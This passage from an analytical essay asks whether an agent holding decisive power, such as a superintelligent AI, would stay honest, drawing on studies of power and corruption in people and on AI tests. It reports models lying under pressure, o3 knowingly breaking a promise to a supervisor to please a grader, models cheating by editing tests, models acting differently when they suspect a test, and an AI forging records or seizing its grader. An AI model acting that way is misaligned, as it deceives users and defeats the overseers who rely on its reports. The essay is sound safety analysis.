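This argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing separate AIs with narrower goals. Gans concedes that it fails if a single AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) argues that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals in the same way they threaten people. Replying to critics on the Alignment Forum, he said that the danger is the same whether an AI builds a successor or rewrites its own code, because either way the new version might have different goals and wouldn't want to change back. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav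 call the task of building a more capable AI that shares one's goals the "successor alignment problem". Thompson assumes that a superintelligence could at least control its helpers.

If Gans and Salib are right, an agent might choose not to become very powerful. But an agent that already has decisive power must have found a way around the problem or been lucky. Their arguments are also mostly about whether a helper will be faithful to the agent, not whether the agent will be honest with the helper.

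An agent's honesty towards its copies matters more if they want different things. Copies of a paperclip-maker all want the same paperclips, so one that misled another would usually be working against its own goal. They can tell each other the truth because it is useful, and need a settled disposition to be honest only as protection against mistakes. The merchant, however, wants profit for *herself*. If she made a copy that also wanted profit for itself, the two would be rivals, and each might gain by cheating the other. They would have much the same reasons for honesty as ordinary traders, and neither would have decisive power unless it could overpower the other.

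Honesty among copies need not extend to anyone else. Spies who deceive foreigners can still trust their colleagues. A copy that saw another lie to people might worry that the other would lie to it next, particularly if their goals had begun to diverge and might diverge further. But if they could check that they still shared a goal, each could explain why the other lied to people and not to it.

An agent about to build a stronger successor is in much the same position as the people who once made a deal with the young AI. It needs a more powerful being to keep its promises after the agent can no longer enforce them. It could build the successor to keep promises only to its maker, or to keep promises to weaker beings in general. The agent would give up less under the narrow rule, but the general rule might last longer because later versions would have no reason to argue about who counted as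 their maker. Suppose the narrow rule has a 99% chance of surviving each new version and the general rule 99.9%. Over a hundred versions, the narrow rule has about a 37% chance of lasting and the general one about 90%. If lasting protection is worth 100 to the maker, the general rule is worth about 53 more, well above the 24 that the powerful agent gained by dropping its honesty when J was 30.

Whether a general rule would last better is a guess. And the maker only has to put the rule into its successors, so it could keep lying to people itself until it handed over power, although people would be better off afterwards.

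An AI that makes other AIs would have a reason to treat people well if its successors were likely to follow its example. *Honorable AI* briefly considers an AI that is nice to its creators so that the AIs it creates will be nice to it. Kaarel thinks this motive is unlikely to make an AI strongly obedient to its creators. It might still lead the AI to keep a promise to them, which requires much less than obedience. But a successor clever enough to be dangerous could see the difference between betraying people and betraying an AI with goals like its own.

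### Judges the agent has not met

As in the earlier example, T is higher if the agent may be wrong that its power is decisive. The agent might also one day face someone it knows nothing about, such as a distant civilisation, whoever runs the simulation it might be living in, or a rival that arises later.

A small chance of meeting such a judge could matter a lot. If the agent would lose 2,400 by meeting a judge who disapproved of its lies, a 1% chance of meeting one would cancel the gain of 24 from dropping its honesty.

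However, an unknown judge might punish honesty instead. Someone running a simulation, for example, might want to see how ruthless an agent can be and switch off the honest ones. If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance of a judge who punishes lying and a 1% chance of one who punishes honesty just as severely, it has only as much reason to be honest as a 1% chance of the first judge alone would give it. If it has no idea which judge is more likely, the possibility of being judged gives it no reason either way. The agent can better predict how a later rival of similar strength would behave. Such a rival would have to decide whether to make agreements with the agent or fight it, and would presumably prefer a partner that keeps its word.

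The agent's reasons for honesty also depend on what these judges could observe. The agent can't overtake light leaving its territory, so a distant civilisation might see that it had destroyed a city or taken over a star system it had promised to leave alone. That civilisation would be much less likely to see that the merchant had lied to a customer about a jar. To impress such observers, the agent would need to show restraint and perhaps keep very large promises, but it wouldn't need to be truthful in everyday matters. On the theories in which agents choose policies, it might also have to consider civilisations that could predict its behaviour without seeing any of it. The makers of a simulation, however, could see everything, including lies that fooled everyone inside it.

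A later rival would probably have to rely on records, especially of how the agent had behaved while nobody could punish it. But the rival would know that the agent had controlled all the archives during those years and could have forged them. An honest record would be convincing only if somebody else had kept a copy that the agent couldn't alter. Without such a copy, the agent could lie freely and still present the same history as an honest agent.

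Unlike the other reasons, uncertainty about judges favours honesty towards almost everyone. The agent can't safely choose whom to lie to, because it doesn't know whose treatment a judge would care about or which lies would leave traces. It could start with the lies that seem least likely to leave traces, but it might be wrong about which those are.

The agent may also be able to reduce its uncertainty by exploring. If it searches a million star systems and finds nobody, it can worry less about distant civilisations, though it will have learned little about simulators. It has some reason to stay honest while it looks, because it can start lying later but can't take back a lie that someone has already recorded. This holds only if it doesn't give up too much by waiting. If it has promised people a tenth of the universe, it might lose little, because it could leave their share untouched for a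 long time and still take it later.

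## Whether gaining power makes people less honest

Nobody has ever held decisive power, but many people have gained some power over others, and researchers have given students small amounts of it to see how they behave. This evidence can show whether people behave worse when they have power, but it is harder to tell why. Someone who starts to cheat may have reconsidered her honesty and concluded that it no longer serves her goals, as the merchant does in the argument for discarding honesty, or she may just have grown careless.

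### Leaders who broke their own standard

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had business students at a Swiss university divide real money. In their first study, they picked 162 leaders at random from 478 students. A leader could keep the default division, give up 10 points so that a follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while their followers lost 180. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who took a selfish option.

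| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second study is closer to the merchant's case, because the students first said what was right. Before they knew who would lead, they chose the division that a "responsible leader" should make, and only about 3% chose the selfish one. Everyone then learned this result. Each of the 168 leaders made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third.

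Among leaders who had originally rejected the selfish option, 47% of those with low power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of power, because the high-power group behaved a little worse even in the first stage, when everyone had the same power. The change within each group is a better guide. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would make no selfish choice in a stage fell from 40% to 34% and then to 22%. For low-power leaders, it stayed at about 50%.

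But the leaders with more power also faced different temptations. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20 instead of 60, and the fourth option tripled the leader's gain. Someone who would refuse a gain of 50 but accept one of 150 would look decent in the first stage and corrupt in the third without having changed. In the terms of the earlier test, G had risen. Bendahan and colleagues think that power makes people feel less discomfort about breaking a social norm, but they inferred this from the leaders' choices. The leaders also didn't lie or break promises. They broke a standard that most of them had endorsed, which is a related but different failing.

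### Cheating in private

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010), in *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, came closer to testing lying. They asked 61 Dutch students to write about a time when they had a lot of power or very little. About half of the students then rolled two ten-sided dice in a closed cubicle to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, and reported the result themselves. Those who had written about having power claimed more tickets. The rest judged whether it was acceptable to over-report travel expenses. The powerful group was stricter, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In four more experiments, with 277 students, people who felt powerful were harder on other people's offences, such as keeping a stolen bicycle, than on their own.

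Investigating committees established fraud in 55 publications by the second author, Diederik Stapel, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012). An online bibliography, *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, reports that Lammers said the committee cleared the hypocrisy paper. Tilburg University's repository also marks a related paper, *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (2011), as not fraudulent. The hypocrisy paper is therefore probably genuine, but its evidence is weak for other reasons. Only about 30 students rolled the dice. The accepted manuscript also lists 172 participants in its second, third and fourth experiments, while the statistics it reports for them imply 188.

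A larger study using the same kind of writing exercise did not find the effect. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, had 178 working adults in Britain write about having power or about someone having power over them, then report how many of six puzzles they had solved, for a bonus. Three of the puzzles had no solution, so anyone who claimed more than three was lying. Those who had written about having power lied no more than the others. In another experiment, they made some students managers, who would help decide their assistants' rewards. The managers were slightly less inclined than the assistants to excuse cutting corners.

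The effect of power also shrank across experiments on withholding information. In the first experiment in *When those who know do share*, participants whose only goal was the task shared an average of 0.80 important pieces of private information if they had power and 1.71 if they didn't. The averages were 1.15 and 1.62 in the second experiment, and 1.37 and 1.71 in the third. The paper concludes that power does not undermine sharing.

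### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Power may mainly free people to do what they were already inclined to do. According to Bendahan and colleagues' summary, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more self-interested if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. *Power can increase but also decrease cheating* (2023) describes an experiment that first led one group to think well of cheating and another to think badly of it. Feeling powerful then increased cheating in the first group and reduced it in the second. If power works like this, it might make a merchant who dislikes lying even more honest.

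Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their honesty did not detectably protect them from the effect of power. With only 168 leaders, the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

Power may also go to people who were already dishonest. Kim and Guinote asked 179 employees to throw a virtual die five times and report the total, which the program had fixed at 12. Participants needed 14 to qualify for a well-paid further study, and 35% of them claimed to have reached it. Those with power at work were more likely to lie. They were also more dominant, meaning more forceful and insistent on getting their way, and dominant people lied more whether or not they had power. When the analysis accounted for dominance, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant,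 but it had shrunk by only about a sixth, so power may still have an effect of its own.

The merchant was honest for twenty years before she took over the city, so a tendency for dishonest people to gain power is weak evidence about her. But if actual rulers were often dishonest before they gained power, their conduct is a poor guide to how power would affect someone like her.

Research on social class has had similar trouble. Piff and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically than others, for example by cutting off other drivers or lying in a negotiation, and traced this partly to a more favourable view of greed. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* repeated the study about greed four times. In the last attempt, social class made no detectable difference to undergraduates' willingness to act unethically,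 whether or not the researchers had first prompted them to think about greed.

*Social class, power, and selfishness* did find the original pattern, with upper-class people more likely to act unethically, but only when the act benefited themselves. When it benefited someone else, lower-class people were more likely to do it. The paper attributes the effect of class to people's sense of power. If that is right, power should increase a selfish merchant's temptation to lie for profit more than a benevolent ruler's temptation to lie for her people.

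### What the pooled results show

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, or respect from others, behaved less unethically. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 154 papers and found a correlation of 0.19 between power and a group of behaviours that includes being dishonest, aggressive or self-serving. If half of all people behaved badly in these ways, a correlation of that size would mean that about 60% of the powerful did so, compared with about 40% of the powerless. However, both analyses mix experiments that gave people power with studies that only observed who had it, so some of the difference may come from which people gain power.

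Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, looked at experiments that made people feel powerful for a short time. Across 106 results from nearly 15,000 participants, this had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, but the effect seemed to depend on whether anyone could see them. When others could, people who felt powerful helped more, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could, which is the situation of an agent whose lies can't be detected, they helped less, by 0.37, though this could be due to chance. These two figures come from only 23 of the results, and the table of individual studies lists several negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, which suggests that some signs are wrong.

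Power can also remove a reason to lie. Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, report that people with less power lie more to make themselves look good. Once the merchant is powerful, she no longer needs to exaggerate her success, so G falls as power grows for lies of this kind.

On average, power probably makes people somewhat more likely to cheat for their own benefit, but there is little evidence that it makes honest people lie. A better test would give people real power, keep the gain from lying the same for everyone, and fix the method of analysis in advance.

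### Diplomats who could ignore their fines

The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied people who had escaped punishment without gaining power over anyone. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. In the five years before that, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats ran up about 250 unpaid tickets each per year, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt generally left more tickets unpaid. The city then gained the right to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid tickets fell by almost 98%.

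Removing the same penalty therefore affected people very differently. The Norwegians kept behaving well for five years although nobody in New York could make them, which is hard to explain if people obey such rules only because they fear punishment. They may still have had something to lose, since a foreign ministry can recall a diplomat who embarrasses it. The fall of 98% suggests that most of the offenders responded to incentives. But ignoring a parking fine isn't lying, and people who never felt bound by such fines had no disposition to obey that they could discard.

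### Treaties broken and kept

States sometimes gain something closer to decisive power over a weaker party. MIRI cites Europeans who broke treaties with Native American tribes, and also the East India Company. In the eighteenth century the Company offered to make Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, the ruler of Bengal, and soon afterwards it effectively ruled Bengal itself. MIRI suggests that European decision-makers may have felt nothing about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them. It also points out that their countries had no spotless reputation to lose, so T was already low.

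Governments have also kept some promises long after the other side could no longer enforce them. In the Treaty of Canandaigua (1794), the United States promised the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a yearly supply of goods and undisturbed possession of their lands. It still sends them cloth every year. But in the 1960s it built the Kinzua Dam, which flooded about 10,000 acres of land the treaty had guaranteed to the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations. The promise it broke was much more expensive to keep than the promise of goods, as the test would predict when T is small and G differs greatly between promises.

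The officials who built the dam had not signed the treaty, so a state that breaks an old promise is more like an agent's successor than like a merchant who has changed her mind. This example shows how power affects promises made by others, which people may find easier to break than their own.

### Reasoned revision or drift

The writing exercises can't show whether people give up honesty because it no longer benefits them, since remembering an experience of power doesn't make a lie safer or more profitable. Both groups of Dutch students rolled their dice in the same closed cubicles for the same prizes. If the memory of power made some of them cheat, it must have done so by changing what they focused on or how they saw themselves.

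The last experiment by Lammers and colleagues also points to self-image. When students wrote about power they felt they did not deserve, they judged their own offences more harshly than other people's. Someone calculating the benefits of an offence would have no reason to care whether she deserved her power. Wei and Jiao likewise found that *feeling* powerful explained much more of people's behaviour than their actual position did.

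The diplomats and governments look more calculating because they responded to penalties and costs, but the evidence shows only what they did. A diplomat might have decided that paying fines was pointless, or might have thrown away one ticket on a busy day and gradually stopped opening the envelopes. The experiment with fifteen decisions can't separate deliberate choice from gradual habit either, because the high-power leaders faced different temptations at each stage and might have become worse over time anyway.

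If power mostly makes people drift into dishonesty, the human evidence gives little support to the premise Revision, because a ruler can drift without ever reviewing her honesty. A ruler who knew that power has this effect on people would also have to put J higher.

Other kinds of mind may not share people's tendency to be corrupted by power, or their resistance to it. Bendahan and colleagues found that power had its largest effect on leaders with high testosterone, which an AI doesn't have, and Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of corruption wouldn't apply to an AI either. But an AI might also lack whatever kept the Norwegian diplomats paying. MIRI thinks weaker AIs may keep deals if training has taught them to talk like honourable humans, because that way of talking still controls much of what they do. It expects this to fail in a superintelligence. The results about incentives are more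 likely to apply to other kinds of mind, because any agent that chooses by outcomes has some reason to respond to a larger gain or a missing penalty.

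## What tests of AI systems show about honesty when incentives change

No AI system has held decisive power, so no experiment has put a model in the merchant's position after she takes over the city. Researchers can only change what a model expects to gain from honesty, or who wants it to lie, and see whether it stays honest. The results bear mainly on the premise Ground. A model that is honest only for the rewards should become less honest once it believes that lying brings more reward, but that belief should make little difference if the model values honesty for its own sake.

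### Contradicting one's own beliefs

A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken rather than lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by comparing models' answers under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. Each of the 1,500 test cases gives the model a reason to contradict its beliefs, such as instructions to keep a fact private and tell the user a different story. The researchers identify those beliefs by asking the neutral questions repeatedly and checking that the answers are consistent. If a model always answers no when asked neutrally whether San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths, it is lying if it claims under pressure that the zoo has them.

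In early 2025, lie rates among ten leading models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, GPT-4o from November 2024 has an honesty score of 60%, while the best models score about 96%. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 82% with it and 72% without. But the score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no clear belief. These make up roughly 25% to 35% of a model's responses. A model that scored 96% with 30% of its responses in these two categories would have openly stated its belief in only 66% of cases.

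Newer models aren't always more honest. Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did worse than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) traces the decline to system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users arrive. When system prompts called for it, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was a fake or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claims as false but went along with them, partly because it considered the requests "low-harm".

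Mythos 5.1 seems to have lacked an honesty disposition in these cases, because an agent with one doesn't weigh the harm of each lie. It also seems to have broken the rule against white lies in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. People tell white lies because they expect them to be kind or harmless, so that rule leaves Claude little room to judge each lie by its benefits. However, MASK builds the intention to deceive into its scenarios without checking that the model has it, so Mythos 5.1 may have taken some of these requests for writing exercises. Models do often recognise their answers as lies, though. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the test 84% of the time.

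Mythos 5.1 excused its falsehoods because they did little harm to other people, not because they benefited it, so it resembled the benevolent ruler more than the selfish merchant. Its honesty also depended on what each party wanted. In Anthropic's automated audit, which covered many situations besides pressure to lie, it was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished a task when it hadn't.

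To find out why some models lie more than others, Ren and colleagues also estimated how much each model values honesty from its preferences among outcomes such as returning a lost wallet or forging a supervisor's signature. Models that valued the honest outcomes more lied less often. This suggests that these models, like the merchant who valued honesty as much as a profit of 30, have honesty as one goal among several and lie when another goal outweighs it. But the same training could have produced both the preferences and the behaviour. A model could also prefer honest outcomes only because they usually have good results, in which case Ground would still be true of it.

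### A promise that depends on the grader

MASK puts models under pressure to lie, but it doesn't change what they believe their training rewards. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn from this to do what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. The model noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

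A model that seeks reward and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes how they trained two copies of a model on large sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents had to set the grader against the developers because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that its developers want the same thing and do it to please them.

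Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, and what three simple kinds of agent would do.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
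|---|---|---|
| Agent that serves the grader | Always breaks it | Never breaks it |
| Agent that serves its developers | Never breaks it | Always breaks it |
| Agent that values its word for its own sake | Never breaks it | Never breaks it |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved much like an agent that serves the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, it noted that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that graders usually check whether the code passes its tests. It wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then went ahead. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The grader's preferences had a small effect on the early version and a large effect on the late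 version.

The documents did more to make the late version honest than to make it dishonest. It had broken its promise at about the same high rate before training on any of them, and believing that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%. On this task, its honesty behaved like a policy that tracks reward, as Ground requires.

But these versions came from a training run that aimed to increase ability and included no safety training. They are more like MIRI's used-car salesman than the merchant, who really became honest. A closer test would train a model to be honest, convince it that honesty no longer benefited it, and see how long it stayed honest. That test would show whether the model's honesty was reflectively stable only if the model could also rewrite itself. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

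There are signs of the same tendency in other models. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each would follow the grader's preference on a trivial point of coding style when someone else preferred the opposite. The grader's preference shifted the choices of the cheating gpt-oss-120b by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned cheating, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models give more weight to the grader's preferences in general. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training.

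A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, but decisive power would affect them differently. As they point out, a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to satisfy graders that can no longer affect its other goals. This is the same as the argument for discarding honesty, with the grader in place of the merchant's customers. A model that sought approval for its own sake would still seek it, but might seize control of the grader and give itself high scores whatever it did, like Bostrom's AI that pleases its sponsor with electrodes. Neither model would have much reason to keep its promises to people.

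### Why varied training can favour pleasing the grader

The late version of o3 also followed the grader on coding style more than the early version did, while o3's responses to conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The online essay *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation. It uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even if such reasoning is very rare at first.

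To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step on which a strategy succeeds makes it 1% more common. Each habit works on only one kind of task, while thinking about what the grader wants works on all of them. At the start, each habit is 1,000 times as common as thinking about the grader. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies succeed on every step and the ratio doesn't change. With two kinds, each habit succeeds on only 500 steps and ends up about seven times as common as thinking about the grader. With ten kinds, thinking about the grader becomes nearly eight times as common as any one habit.

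Honesty can also work as a strategy on many kinds of task, so varied training could favour it. If honest answers scored best on 950 of the 1,000 steps, thinking about the grader would gain on honesty by a factor of only 1.6, and an AI that started out mostly honest would probably stay that way. The factor would be about 145 if honest answers scored best on only 500 steps. An AI may therefore easily learn never to lie, as the earlier comparison with human honour suggested, but only if its lies seldom fool the grader. This simple model can't predict how often real training will produce honesty, though the o3 results do fit its main prediction that a general strategy of pleasing the grader can spread.

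### Models that suspect a test

The main weakness of all these tests is that models often suspect they are being tested. A model that is honest only when someone may be checking can then look the same as one that is always honest. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they described the grader's wishes in the prompt, and one model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers changed models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem, but they warn that more capable models may notice such changes too.

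Anthropic has measured how often Claude suspects it is being tested by examining its internal activity during audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay by cheema (2026), gives these figures and objects that Anthropic reports little about whether the suspicion makes Claude behave better or worse, or by how much. The constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed", and the 43% figure alone can't show whether it does.

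How often a model suspects it is being tested could greatly affect what its honesty score means. Suppose two models each score 96% for honesty, lying in 4% of test cases but never when they suspect a test. If the first suspects a test in half the cases, it lies in 8% of the rest, while if the second suspects one in 96% of cases, it lies in all of the rest.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model can think about graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 did this in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading.

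A model that had been through thousands of artificial situations might also stay honest for a while after it gained decisive power, because it suspected that this was another test. If that suspicion were its only reason for honesty, it would start to lie once it was confident enough that the power was real.
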